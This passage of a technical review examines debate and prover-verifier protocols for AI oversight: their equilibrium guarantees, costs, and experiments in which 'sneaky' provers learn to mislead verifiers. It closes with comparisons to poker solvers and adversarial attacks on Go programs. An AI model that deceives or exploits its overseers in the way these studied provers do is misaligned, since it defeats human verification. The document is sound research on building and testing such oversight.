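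The drawback is that the record can be very long. A model may have learned shortcuts that give it an answer in a few steps, while a version of its reasoning that humans could check might be as long as its training data. For a pull request, the coder would have to document every part of the code fully enough to answer any objection in advance. The theorem also assumes that the honest debater has already found a solution and only has to defend it, so it puts no limit on the work needed to find one.

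### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator only has to assign a probability to each subclaim, not find the false one, so the argument can stay short. The prover wins points by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong. In the prime-number example, the estimator can state that exactly one of the eight subclaims is false and give each a 7/8 chance of being true. The prover has not found the divisor either, so it cannot identify a probability that is far off.

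With three levels of subclaims ($k=3$) and stability $\rho=4$, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability and pays the prover 1/256 if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
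3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether it makes the claim true (1) or false (0). If the prover has called the earlier probability too low, it receives this result minus that probability. If it has said too high, it receives the negative of that amount. The weight on this payment is 1/64 in the first round, 1/16 in the second and 1/4 in the third.
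4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After three rounds, the prover makes the same kind of prediction about the remaining subclaim. A human judges that subclaim, and the prover gains or loses the difference between the judgement and the estimator's probability, at full weight.

The estimator's payoff is always the negative of the prover's.

**Stability** limits how far errors can spread. A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a $\delta$ chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most a $\rho\delta$ chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the majority requires misjudging a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If a random quarter of the supporting studies is misjudged each time, each has only a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but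 the conclusion can be reversed every time, so $\rho=4$. The prime-number argument needs all eight subclaims to be true. If one subclaim, chosen at random, is always wrong, each has only a 1/8 chance of being wrong, but the argument always fails, so $\rho=8$.

The July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrects this definition. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others), which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (each subclaim's overall chance of being true). Chen, Li and Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

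The corrected theorem has two parts. **Completeness** protects an honest prover. If the prover can answer the question and every subclaim, and its decomposition is stable, its expected payoff is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{k+1}}$$

against any estimator, however powerful. With $\rho=4$ and $k=3$, this is 1/256.

The estimator cannot gain by lying, because it loses at least four times what the lie gains. Suppose the right answer is yes and the estimator understates the probability by $e$, which gains it $e/256$ on the opening draw. The honest prover then says that the probability is too low. If the estimator now gives the true probabilities for the subclaims, it loses $e/64$. It can avoid this only by understating subclaims too, and because $\rho=4$, at least one of them must be off by $e/4$ or more. The prover picks that subclaim. The next round has four times the weight, so if the estimator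 tells the truth there, it loses at least $\tfrac{e}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{16}$, which is again $e/64$. If it lies in every round, the human judge finds an error of at least $e/64$ at full weight.

**Soundness** limits a dishonest prover. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator strategy that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{k+1}}+\eta,$$

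where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. This holds even if the prover's argument is unstable and nobody can resolve its subclaims. It largely meets the selection argument, because the estimator is built for whatever subclaims the given prover tends to produce. But if the prover changes its strategy, the estimator may have to change too.

The protocol gets this safety by rejecting some correct arguments. An honest prover who argued by ranges that a large number is prime would lose, because its argument looks just like the obfuscated one. It would need a stable argument, which does exist for prime numbers. The prover can apply a refined version of the quick test with 99 randomly chosen numbers in place of 2 and claim that the number passes most of the tests. If the number is prime, it passes all of them. Reversing the majority would take errors in about half, so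 $\rho$ is about 2. Stable arguments may not exist in other subjects. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems written before the correction, predicts that most practical computations contain at least one unstable point, such as an early restatement of the problem that, if wrong, ruins everything after it.

### The cost of the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's computation as comparable to the prover's. More exactly, for questions of $n$ bits, they prove that a circuit of size

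$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,k^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

is enough, where each gate may consult the prover's strategy. The factor $2^{3q}$ arises because the estimator gives a probability for every combination of truth values, and $q$ subclaims have $2^q$ combinations. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 1,536 for three subclaims, about 164,000 for five and about 11 billion for ten. Arguments therefore have to branch narrowly.

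The margin $\eta$ increases the bound on the number of gates. The equilibrium theorem sets $\eta$ to $\epsilon/\rho^{k+1}$, so for $\epsilon=0.01$, $\rho=4$ and $k=3$, the factor $1/\eta^2$ is about 655 million. With three subclaims per level, the bound is about 9 trillion gates, multiplied by the length of the question and an unknown constant. This is an upper limit, and much smaller estimators may work, but the bound alone is too large to be convincing evidence that the two players need similar amounts of computing power.

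The theorem also shows only that a fairly small estimator exists, not that any feasible method would find one. The proof builds the estimator by gradient descent on a series of losses, each measuring how well the prover can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Computing these losses requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable here and invites researchers to prove it or find a counterexample.

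### The accuracy that the guarantee requires

The equilibrium theorem combines completeness and soundness. Take any $\alpha$-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads, and suppose the prover answers a fraction $\gamma$ of questions incorrectly. By soundness, its payoff is at most $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{k+1}+\eta+\alpha$. By completeness, it could have earned at least $(1-2\epsilon)/\rho^{k+1}$ by being honest. At an approximate equilibrium, these differ by at most $\alpha$, so

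$$\gamma\le 2\epsilon+(\eta+2\alpha)\rho^{k+1}<5\epsilon .$$

The last step uses $\eta=\epsilon/\rho^{k+1}$ and the requirement that $\alpha<\epsilon/\rho^{k+1}$. For a guarantee of 95 per cent correct answers, $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The required accuracy then depends heavily on the stability and depth of the argument:

| Stability $\rho$ | Depth $k$ | Honest payoff guarantee | Required accuracy $\alpha$ |
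|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4,096 | 0.0000024 |
| 8 | 3 | 1/4,096 | 0.0000024 |

At $\rho=4$ and $k=3$, each player must be within 0.00004 of its best achievable payoff. The theorem's other conditions are just as strict. The prover must be able to answer the question and all its subclaims, and the decomposition must be stable. Each of these conditions may fail on at most one question in 25,600. Engineers rarely know a language model's behaviour that precisely.

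The proof requires this accuracy, but real training might produce honest provers with far less. The choice of protocol and subject still matters a great deal, because halving $\rho$ at depth three makes the tolerance sixteen times larger. Halving $\rho$ may be easier than improving optimisation sixteenfold.

### A protocol with an explicit challenger

A later protocol removes much of the difficulty on the challenger's side. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) noticed that stability equals fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity that is the solution of a linear program. The challenger can also use this program to find where to look.

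In their protocol, the claimant breaks its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The challenger computes the sensitivity of the argument. If it exceeds $\rho$, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the linear program. The debate then repeats on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

Suppose the claimant says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its claim, but at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it counts as supporting are false entries, so picking one of the counted papers at random finds a false entry with probability at least 1/4. If the claimant instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the result, and the challenger wins by pointing this out.

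At every level, the challenger picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$, so a single run catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^k$. With $\rho=4$ and $k=3$, this bound is 1/64, and 191 runs are enough to catch a false answer with 95 per cent probability. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average. Following the protocol honestly is also each player's best choice whatever the other does (a dominant strategy).

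Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. When every level has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, reaching the right verdict with 95 per cent reliability takes at least $0.9\rho^k$ queries, or 58 in this example. In the argument about 8,051, the two levels have sensitivities of 8 and 11, and the product, 88, is the number of possible divisors. A black-box protocol generally has no real shortcut for such an argument. The quick test for primes avoids this limit by using the rules of arithmetic, but human judgement has no known rules of that kind.

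Repeated runs are less useful if the judge makes mistakes. The theorem treats the human's verdict as correct by definition. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true subclaims, an honest claimant would win all 191 runs only about 15 per cent of the time. A developer could tolerate a few losses before rejecting an answer, but would then need more runs to tell honest claimants from dishonest ones.

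### Playing, computing and training

A game can be hard to play honestly, its equilibrium can be hard to compute, or gradient training can fail to reach that equilibrium, and each of these can happen without the others. In the formula game, a few lines of code describe perfect play, which is to search every possible continuation, but no computer can finish that search for a large formula.

Noisy parity has the opposite problem. A network that encodes which bits matter can answer quickly, but finding those bits may be infeasible. In the previous section's prover-critic game, the solution is trivial both to compute and to play, yet gradient training can still fail.

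The debate protocols mostly reduce the difficulty of honest play. Doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater's work to slightly more than the length of the full argument. Prover-estimator debate limits the size of the estimator but leaves open how to compute it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for every update to the prover, so that the estimator stays close to a best response. This is sensible advice, but they do not prove that the training converges, and their theorem does not rule out the kind of hardness the PPAD results describe.

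Li and colleagues say that training is more stable and tractable when honesty is a dominant strategy. They don't prove this, but their protocol gives a good reason to expect it. The challenger follows an explicit procedure that depends only on the structure of the argument, so a developer could program it instead of training it. Only the claimant would then have to learn, so the theorems about min-max problems would no longer apply, and the success of ordinary network training would be a much better precedent.

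The claimant could still have a hard task. It would have to learn to find correct answers and stable arguments for them, and a false answer could survive a single run with probability as high as 63/64. Training would have to work with the small difference in reward between correct and false answers, or use many human judgements on every question.

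## Experiments that train debaters, provers and verifiers

The protocols in the previous section have proofs about their equilibria, but not about training. Only a few groups have trained both sides of an oversight game. Their results range from nearly perfect verifiers on toy problems to a debate in which neither player learned much. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the institute's research agenda, notes that it has been hard to show benefits from debates of more than two turns, even with the frontier models of 2024. It also calls for trials of the newer probabilistic protocols on real language models, which one pair of researchers has carried out.

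### A prover-estimator debate that did not learn

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debate with small models from Meta's Llama family. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct, and the prover broke that claim into subclaims. They replaced the human judge with an "oracle", a majority vote over several calls to commercial models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0).

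Guan and Hou started the prover and the estimator as copies of the same one-billion-weight model and trained them separately for up to 100 iterations. Each iteration included three debates on every question in a batch. They updated the estimator every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the oracle's true-or-false labels. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times. The prover's updates used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, with a Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from the original model.

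Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed close to 0.6. Its Brier score kept fluctuating, though it never reached some of the worst values that Guan and Hou had recorded without training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its divergence from the original model barely changed. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters looked similar, with rewards near zero. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations.

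A transcript from the three-billion-weight model gives some idea of what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and its second had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although its input included the passage.

### Whether the failure was structural

Guan and Hou describe these failures as "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They think the game gives the players the right incentives, but gradient training cannot get the players to follow them. If they were right, this would be important evidence for the pessimist, but simpler explanations fit their data better.

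The prover's divergence from the original model stayed flat, and the prover hardly changed. If it had been cycling or spiralling like the players in the earlier examples, it would have drifted away from the original model at least some of the time. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with the flat divergence, and they also say that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. The flat divergence is compatible with the softmax stall in the prover-critic game, where a player that is almost certain of a bad choice receives a tiny gradient. It is also compatible with too little training, since one would expect little change from 20 updates with a noisy reward. Recording how certain the prover was of its choices would have helped to distinguish these two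 explanations.

Min-max optimisation is an even less plausible explanation for the estimator's failure, because the estimator was not playing a zero-sum game. In the theoretical protocol its payoff is the negative of the prover's, but here it learned from labels while the prover that supplied its subclaims stayed nearly the same. That is close to ordinary supervised learning on fixed data, where the precedent of network training should apply best. If an estimator cannot learn even then, the likely causes are the model and the labels. An accuracy of 0.6 is also weak in itself, since an estimator that labelled every subclaim true would match it if three in five were true.

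The labels may well have been poor, because the oracle judged the last subclaim of each debate and its verdict also determined the labels of the claims above it. When a subclaim had little to do with its parent, the parent's label could be close to arbitrary. Training did not directly reward coherent subclaims, so it gave the prover little incentive to fix this.

Guan and Hou acknowledge several of these problems, including small models, limited computing power and shallow debates. The runs with larger models only partly answer the objection about scale. On the same schedule, 120 iterations would give the prover 24 updates, so the largest model would have been almost as undertrained as the smallest. There were too few updates, but their ratio was reasonable, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator more often than the prover.

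A weaker version of the structural claim is more plausible. With stability $\rho=4$ and three levels of subclaims, the theory guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/256. Suppose that payoffs from single debates have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.5. To distinguish an average payoff $m$ from zero by two standard errors takes

$$n=\left(\frac{2s}{m}\right)^2$$

debates, which is 65,536 when $m=1/256$. With one level of subclaims, $m$ is 1/16 and 256 debates are enough. So the protocol itself can make the reward for honesty too faint for a small experiment to detect. But this is a problem of sampling, and more debates would solve it. PPAD-hardness would remain even if every gradient were exact.

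### A game where the order of play decides the outcome

Anil and colleagues earlier studied a game small enough to analyse by hand. The prover sees a bit and always wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send the true bit or a blank message, but not the false bit. In the honest protocol, the prover sends 1 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier answers 1 only when it receives a 1.

They proved that gradient descent finds this protocol when both players learn simultaneously, from any starting point that gives each permitted message some probability. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that a small penalty keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. When the prover moves first and accounts for the verifier's response, gradient descent instead ends with the prover sending only blanks.

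The difference comes from the log losses. If the prover sends only blanks, the verifier has to guess, and the prover's average loss is $-\log\tfrac12$, or about 0.69. Under the honest protocol, the prover's loss is close to zero when the bit is 1. When the bit is 0 and the verifier still gives the answer 1 a probability of 1 per cent, the prover's loss is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6. The average is 2.3, so a prover that anticipates the verifier's response gets a lower loss by sending only blanks. Training converges in both versions, and whether the result is useful depends only on the choice of game.

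Anil and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the simultaneous game, with 16 possible messages and five verifier updates for each prover update. The verifier learned the honest protocol after about 400 iterations. In a second task, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image but could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for a location. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when the correct answer was the one it was rewarded for, and the location of the most misleading patch otherwise.

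The researchers did not trust the verifier's training accuracy, because a verifier can score well by noticing quirks in its prover's messages. They froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised the messages directly. In the image task, 100 per cent of the verifier's positive answers were still correct after further prover training, and 99 per cent after direct optimisation. When a verifier had been trained with a purely cooperative prover, none of its positive answers were correct in either test. These tests measure how much the prover could still gain, which is one part of exploitability.

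This is good evidence that gradient training can solve an oversight game when the game is tiny and an honest protocol is easy to represent. It also shows that training can easily fail for mundane reasons. Anil and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, a batch size of 2,000 and sufficiently wide networks were crucial even in the game with a single input bit.

Training can also fail because of the protocol. *Neural Interactive Proofs* proves that Anil and colleagues' match between equilibria and sound protocols depends on restrictions on the players. Without those restrictions, there are problems on which a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system, so a verifier could reach the equilibrium and still accept false claims. The paper proposes protocols that allow longer exchanges, and reports experiments on code validation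 with language models and on a toy problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. It also distinguishes a verifier that is right on average, the usual goal in machine learning, from one that is reliable on every input.

### Training against earlier provers

The most thorough experiment with language models is still Kirchner et al. (2024), which trained the two players in turn. Each round began by training a fresh verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. A fresh prover then trained against that verifier in both helpful and sneaky roles. Neither player kept its weights between rounds, and only the mixture of solutions changed.

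This design resembles the best-response methods in the section on convergence more than gradient descent-ascent, because only one network learns at a time and the verifier is trained against all the provers so far. The regret theorems do not strictly apply, because the prover responds only to the latest verifier and its helpful role makes the game partly cooperative. But since each stage trains one network while the other is fixed, the success of ordinary training gives some reason to expect each stage to work.

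The method worked fairly well. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights, which might have slowed the sneaky one, so Kirchner and colleagues also used three reward functions to train separate provers purely to deceive frozen verifiers. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

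These attacks give only a lower bound on how much the prover could gain, and they do not measure how much the verifier could gain by changing its strategy.

Training results depended heavily on the relative size of the prover and verifier. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover of equal size can more easily predict its verifier's mistakes. They also cannot rule out badly chosen training settings. Someone who saw only the training curves might instead suspect that the game was intractable.

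Kirchner and colleagues' comparison of rewards supports Guan and Hou's general point better than Guan and Hou's own experiment does. One reward gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution was correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role, and a fixed low amount otherwise. Apart from a technicality about the range of scores, this reward met the conditions of the theorem that links equilibria to honest proofs. Yet training went worse with it than with a reward that broke those conditions by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score. Under the reward that fitted the theorem, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct.

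Two rewards can both seem sensible in theory but differ in how well they work in training. The proposed explanation is a misleading shortcut in the data. A designer can try to remove such a shortcut, and the second reward seems to have removed this one.

Human contractors with little time to check each solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. A prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness solved more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible.

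The whole experiment relied on an answer key for the verifier's labels and part of the prover's reward. It therefore provides little evidence about games where the reward comes only from a judge who may be wrong.

### Splitting the prover's job in two

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attribute the helpful prover's lower accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax, to the game's design. The tax may therefore not be a sign that the game is hard to optimise. Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to find correct answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. In its sneaky role, the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

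The solver and the translator were Llama 2 models with seven billion weights, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee ran two rounds on grade-school mathematics and compared the results on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

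The gap between the last two rows is large, but the comparison does not isolate a single cause. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it was bound to be about as accurate as the solver whether or not the verifier had learned anything.

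There is less evidence about verification. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round to find convincing arguments, which Kim and Lee take as a sign of a more robust verifier. Kirchner and colleagues considered this measure ambiguous when two roles share weights. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, though they observed that the text became shorter and more structured. A preliminary run with a verifier of half a billion weights brought only limited improvement.

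An accuracy of 22.3 per cent could be mistaken for a failure of min-max training, but a different division of labour avoided the drop in accuracy with the same kind of optimiser. Kim and Lee's training reward also departs from their own equilibrium theorem, as the best reward of Kirchner and colleagues did. A faithful translator always gains by being more convincing in the theorem, but in training it loses reward for a convincing translation of a wrong answer.

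### Debate about texts and proofs

Experiments that train debaters have had some success on question answering. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. According to the summary in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, this training made the judge more accurate in debate, but not in consultancy, where one model argues for an answer with no opponent. The trained debaters also used more quotations.

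The contrast with consultancy is encouraging because it suggests that the opponent made the extra optimisation useful. Radhakrishnan (2023) had trained the judges as well as the debaters. Kirchner and colleagues report that the debaters became more convincing and the judges more accurate. Radhakrishnan worked mainly with QuALITY, the dataset of Guan and Hou, so the reading questions do not prevent debate training from working. However, the protocol was simpler, and nobody had to assign probabilities to freely worded subclaims.

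Developers want a more accurate judge, but higher accuracy does not show that the debaters are near an equilibrium. Quotations also make the judge's task easier than in a code review, because a program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the text. The debaters' main advantage is that they have read the passage, which Kirchner and colleagues point out is different from being more capable than the judge.

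The largest example may be work on mathematical reasoning published in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Li and colleagues cite. In its training, one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. This suggests that layered checking can be useful at scale, but its relevance to min-max optimisation depends on the rewards. If each critic is rewarded for matching a known grade, then no critic gains reward from another's mistakes, and the training is closer to the supervised learning of Guan and Hou's estimator than to a zero-sum debate.

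### How to tell the causes apart

Computational hardness, a weak signal, a small model and a poor judge can all produce the same flat reward curve. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a task of adjustable size in which a program can label every subclaim. One possibility is a debate about whether most entries in a long list have some property, with each subclaim covering part of the list.

Guan and Hou propose a sensible order of work for their protocol. They would begin with final claims that a program can check, then filter out incoherent subclaims, and then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate on new subclaims. They would then train both players together and leave obfuscated arguments until last. The table below extends this idea to the other explanations.

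| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Replace the AI oracle with exact answers | The estimator starts to learn |
| A model that is too small | Train estimators of several sizes on the same labelled subclaims | Only the larger ones learn |
| Too little training, or a faint reward | Give the prover many more debates against a frozen estimator | Its reward rises slowly |
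| A poor judge or protocol | Compare the answers with the truth once neither player can gain much | Training has settled on wrong answers |
| Interaction between learners | Train each player against a frozen opponent, then both together | Each learns alone, but not together |

Testing for a poor judge requires estimating exploitability, because better training may be enough to fix dishonest debaters unless they are already near an equilibrium, in which case the judge or protocol has to improve. Li and colleagues' protocol, in which only the claimant has to learn, would be a useful comparison for the last row. If claimants learned well there while provers failed on the same questions, the second learner would be a plausible cause, although the two protocols also differ in how strongly they reward honesty.

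Even a clear failure of joint training would not establish computational hardness, because the players might be cycling, which a small penalty or a mixture of past opponents could fix. Hardness is a claim about how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. To test it, the experimenter would have to make the problem steadily larger and record how much computation each of several training methods needs to reach the same exploitability. Hardness would become a serious explanation if every added level of subclaims multiplied the computation by ten for all of the methods, and exact labels and larger models made no difference. Slow, steady growth would count against it, at least for problems of the sizes tested. Guan and Hou, Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee each used a single dataset and did not vary the size of the problem in this way.

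It would also help to include a few games that are hard for a known reason, such as debates in which the prover hides the factors of a large number. If methods failed on these games but succeeded on the rest, that would show that the experiment can detect hardness. AISI has asked for test settings in which small models can reproduce the difficulties of oversight, and synthetic debates like these might take little enough compute to run hundreds of times.

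## Evidence from Go, poker, image generation and robust classification

Engineers have trained other adversarial systems for years, and theorists give opposite accounts of how well this has worked. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis write that simple gradient methods "frequently converge" in games between neural networks, and they look for a hidden structure that would explain this. Bernasconi and Castiglioni describe a "well-documented frustration in practice" and offer their February 2026 hardness theorem as the reason.

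The two sides disagree less than these phrases suggest. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis concede that gradient methods often cycle, diverge or become unstable. They add that engineers mostly train one player close to a best response before updating the other, whereas their theorem covers simple alternation. Bernasconi and Castiglioni cite four papers as evidence of the frustration. In one, Flokas and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent can cycle, but this doesn't show that every efficient method must fail.

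Converged weights can still be far from an equilibrium, so the most useful cases are those where someone measured exploitability or at least bounded it.

### Poker

Poker players hold hidden cards, so good play has to be partly random. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix every bet's size, has about $10^{14}$ decision points. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported essentially solving it in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. They used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which controls regret separately at every decision point. If a player folds when calling would have won two more chips, the program adds to its running regret for not calling there and calls more often in later rounds of training. As with other low-regret methods, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

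According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024), even a perfect opponent would win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets) per hand against this strategy. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths per hand. Computing the strategy took over 900 processor-years, and storing it takes 11 terabytes.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the game can have more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Developers therefore solved a smaller game that merged similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated the solution back to the full game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the resulting programs with an attacker that knows their strategies. The attacker works out how likely each hidden hand is, then picks the best bet on the assumption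 that nobody will bet again. Because the attacker's strategy is legal, its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win. The bound can be loose. Against a player who always calls, a perfect opponent would win about 50 big blinds per hand, but the attacker won 34.

The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition played almost evenly against each other, with margins below 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. But every program that Lisý and Bowling tested, including the second- and third-place finishers, would have lost less to a perfect opponent by folding every hand.

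This failure had little to do with the difficulty of finding equilibria. The programs had approximately solved their small games, but those games were poor copies of the real one. Lisý and Bowling found that merging hands cost considerably more than restricting the bets. A theorem in *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a later no-limit program, separates the two kinds of error. The program solves the next part of the game and relies on estimated values for what comes after. Its exploitability is at most

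$$\frac{k}{\sqrt T}+j\,\varepsilon_E,$$

where $T$ is the number of solving steps, $\varepsilon_E$ is the error in the estimates, and $k$ and $j$ depend on the game. More solving shrinks only the first term, so a program with poor estimates can stay exploitable however well it optimises.

### Policy gradients in games with hidden information

In its original form, CFR needs numbers for every decision point, which is impossible in debate. Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a network so that rewarded actions become more likely. Many game researchers believed that these methods fail when players have hidden information because the two learners keep adapting to each other in cycles, so they built more elaborate methods based on best responses or CFR.

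Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability for five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, the situations a player can tell apart. They trained seven algorithms with 50 settings each, then retrained the best five settings from new random starts, for 7,000 runs in total. The three standard policy gradient methods did best overall, and none of the more elaborate methods outperformed them.

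One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, shows why they can work. At each information state it updates the policy $\pi_t$ to

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$ and $\rho$ is a fixed reference policy. The last term limits the size of each step. The middle term pulls the policy towards $\rho$ and supplies the curvature that stops players from cycling, as in the convergence theorems. PPO has a similar term, an entropy bonus that rewards randomness. Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers may have mistaken a badly chosen setting for a basic limit of the method.

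However, a method can do better than the alternatives and still be far from equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues divide exploitability by two, so that it equals the average payoff of a perfect opponent who plays each side half the time, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent with a neural network (estimated) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
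| Discounted CFR with a full table, 512 rounds | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| Fictitious play with exact best responses, 512 rounds | 0.10 | 0.19 |

An exploitability of 0.14 is equivalent to losing 57 per cent of games to a perfect opponent, with no draws. The table-based solver did hundreds of times better in the same games, so the games are not hard to solve. The shortfall comes from the network and its training. More training would probably reduce it, since preliminary runs kept improving past the 10 million steps that Rudolph and colleagues allowed.

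The last row gives a reason to doubt that training each debater against a mixture of past opponents will work well. Fictitious play received a perfect best response in every round and still ended about as exploitable as the neural network. Accuracy is another problem. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, the prover-estimator guarantee requires each player to be within 0.00004 of its best payoff. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the neural network's average shortfall is about 3,500 times that, and even the table-based solver's is ten times that.

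### Go

Go has no hidden information, its rules are exact, and self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues nevertheless trained an adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group and then capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo the same way.

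Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions with such rings to its self-play training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender and a new attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then froze each defended program and trained fresh attackers against it. The search figure below is the number of "visits", a measure of how much the defender looks ahead before each move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

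| Defence | Attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

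The defences did help. The attacker with the long ring levelled off at a 4 per cent win rate when the defender used 4,096 visits. But that attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train its victim, and the attacker in the row above needed 26 per cent.

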